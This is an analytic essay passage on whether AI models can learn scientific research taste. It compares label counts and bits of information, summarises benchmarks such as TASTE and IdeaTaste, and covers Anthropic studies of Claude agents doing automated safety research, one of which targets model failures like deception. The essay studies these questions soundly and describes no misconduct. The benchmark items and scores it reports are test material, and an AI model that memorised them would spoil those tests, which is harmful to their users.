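A model with *M* examples keeps its advantage over a scientist who has seen *H* outcomes as long as it needs fewer than *M*/*H* examples to learn what the scientist learns from one outcome. This break-even ratio is about 90 for Gong's management models, with 4,479 pitches, against a scientist who has followed 50 projects. It is about 7,200 for Tong's 720,341 pairs against a scientist with 100 projects, which is slightly more than the median for people who publish every year for 16 years.

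These ratios are informative only if a model learns as much from a label as a scientist learns from a project, and about the same thing. The editors in Gong's study learned to rank management research from other people's papers as well as their own projects. A scholar who reads 200 papers a year for 15 years sees 3,000 papers, and she knows which journal published each one. The model's 4,479 labels are only 1.5 times that number.

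If so, having more examples can't explain much of the model's lead over the editors. A better explanation is that the model practised on the exact task in the test, with the same format and four tiers, and was shown the right answer every time. The editors had never practised this way, and might have done considerably better after an afternoon of sorting pitches and checking the answers.

Counting information instead of examples also makes the comparison fairer. A label with four possible values carries at most two bits, and a label recording which of two papers won carries at most one. By the earlier estimate, a project provides about 4.9 bits if the scientist also learns why it succeeded or failed.

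| Comparison | Model | Person | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal labels against own projects | 4,479 | 50 | 90 |
| The same, in bits | 8,958 | 244 | 37 |
| Journal labels against papers read | 4,479 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Citation pairs against own projects | 720,341 | 100 | 7,200 |
| The same, in bits | 720,341 | 488 | 1,500 |

The ratio for citations is still huge when counted in bits, but it is an overestimate, because the same paper can appear in several pairs and the information in those pairs overlaps. More fundamentally, a bit about where a paper appeared may be useless for some decisions. Someone could memorise the journal of every management article ever published and still not notice that an experiment has no control group. For that decision, no number of journal labels would be as useful to a model as one failed project.

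The number of examples a model needs also depends on how it learns and what it already knows. Gong and colleagues trained one model on the management records with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which is roughly Tong's method. It reached 40.3%, while models that learned directly from the labels reached 55% to 59%.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples a system needs much further. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system that learns one researcher's preferences from only 15 comparisons between proposals. It scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. The weights on these criteria start from how the wider field later received similar work, and the system then adjusts them to fit the researcher. In a test with seven researchers in quantum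 algorithms, it captured opposite preferences over the same pairs of proposals. Fifteen comparisons were enough because the system only had to learn how one person differs from the field. However, it learned what each researcher prefers, and some of them may prefer bad projects.

### General models as judges of research

For many research decisions, nobody has thousands of labels to train on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested general models on one such decision, choosing between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five.

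The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. So general ability doesn't seem to carry over to this task.

The researchers' 77% agreement applies only to cases where one of them was sure. Before any discussion or filtering, they agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the preferred proposals would have led to better research. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

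Some of the models' errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though the instructions warned against this. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. It scored 60% overall, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the team removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others, partly because the models picked up crude rules about which techniques particular researchers liked.

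Labels like these take a lot of researchers' time. Four researchers each spent about half an hour on each of 45 questions. That is about 90 hours in total, or nearly an hour per usable pair. At that rate, labeling 5,000 pairs would take one person almost two and a half years of full-time work. A training set the size of Gong's is therefore possible for safety proposals, but someone would have to fund the labeling.

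Research taste also includes coming up with good proposals, which may be harder than choosing between them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then measured how closely the proposals matched papers that people published in 2026, using those papers' similarity to one another as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

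The agents often worked on the same tasks as people, using the same general methods, but rarely arrived at the same specific approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a known problem into a concrete plan. Their detailed results support this for only one of the two models they examined closely. The other, Llama 4 Scout, stayed at about a third of the human level for problems, motivations, approaches and plans.

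Resemblance to later papers is a questionable measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI gave its proposals by far the lowest ratings. The reviewers' scores are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71, while the presentation scores were closer, at 58 and 63. But the human papers had an advantage because researchers had already tried the ideas in them. The six models were also mostly small or cheap, and the strongest systems might do better.

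Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied smaller decisions. Its *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when a researcher at the company, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour before getting back on track. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

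Because the team picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the researcher's choice was easy to beat. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would beat the researcher in most decisions only if the researcher went wrong in more than two thirds of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 is about 0.50). A working researcher at a leading company is unlikely to go wrong that often, so the models were probably worse on average. The 13-point rise in five months is still a real improvement, because all the models faced the same moments. But all the decisions were tactical, so the rise isn't evidence that models have become better at choosing problems.

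### Outcomes that AI agents generate themselves

AI agents can avoid the problem with labels by running experiments, as scientists do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% by proposing ideas, testing them and sharing what they found.

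According to Anthropic, the project took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. If each experiment took an agent two hours, the project produced 400 results at $45 each. The machine learning researcher described earlier saw about 750 experiments in ten years. At that price, agents could run that many for about $34,000.

By the earlier formula, however, 400 results from one project carry only about as much information as three independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.3. Agents would learn more by spreading the same work over many problems. At $18,000 each, 50 projects would cost $900,000, and 5,000 would cost $90 million, which a large AI company could afford. So the second premise of the data-volume argument, that a machine can learn from far more outcomes, looks plausible even if each outcome is a whole project.

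There are reasons to doubt that the machine would learn a scientist's judgment this way. People chose the problem and designed the score, so the agents saw hundreds of outcomes about methods and none about which problem to pick. Their best result also didn't carry over cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic deploys. Small models produce outcomes with less compute, but the lessons learned from them may be wrong for larger models. Agents also don't keep what they have learned for the next project unless someone trains a model on the records or passes on their notes.

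In work that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception, without making the models less capable. They succeeded on all ten, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

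The researchers had a day at most, so the comparison may be a poor guide to what they could do in a month. The failures were also well understood and came with benchmarks, which gave the agents quick, clear feedback on every attempt, so an agent didn't need to know in advance which of 100 ideas was best. It could test them all. That gets harder as experiments become more expensive. At $45 each, 400 tests cost $18,000. If each one needed a $100,000 training run, the same search would cost $40 million, and the agent's choice of which ideas to try first would matter a great deal.
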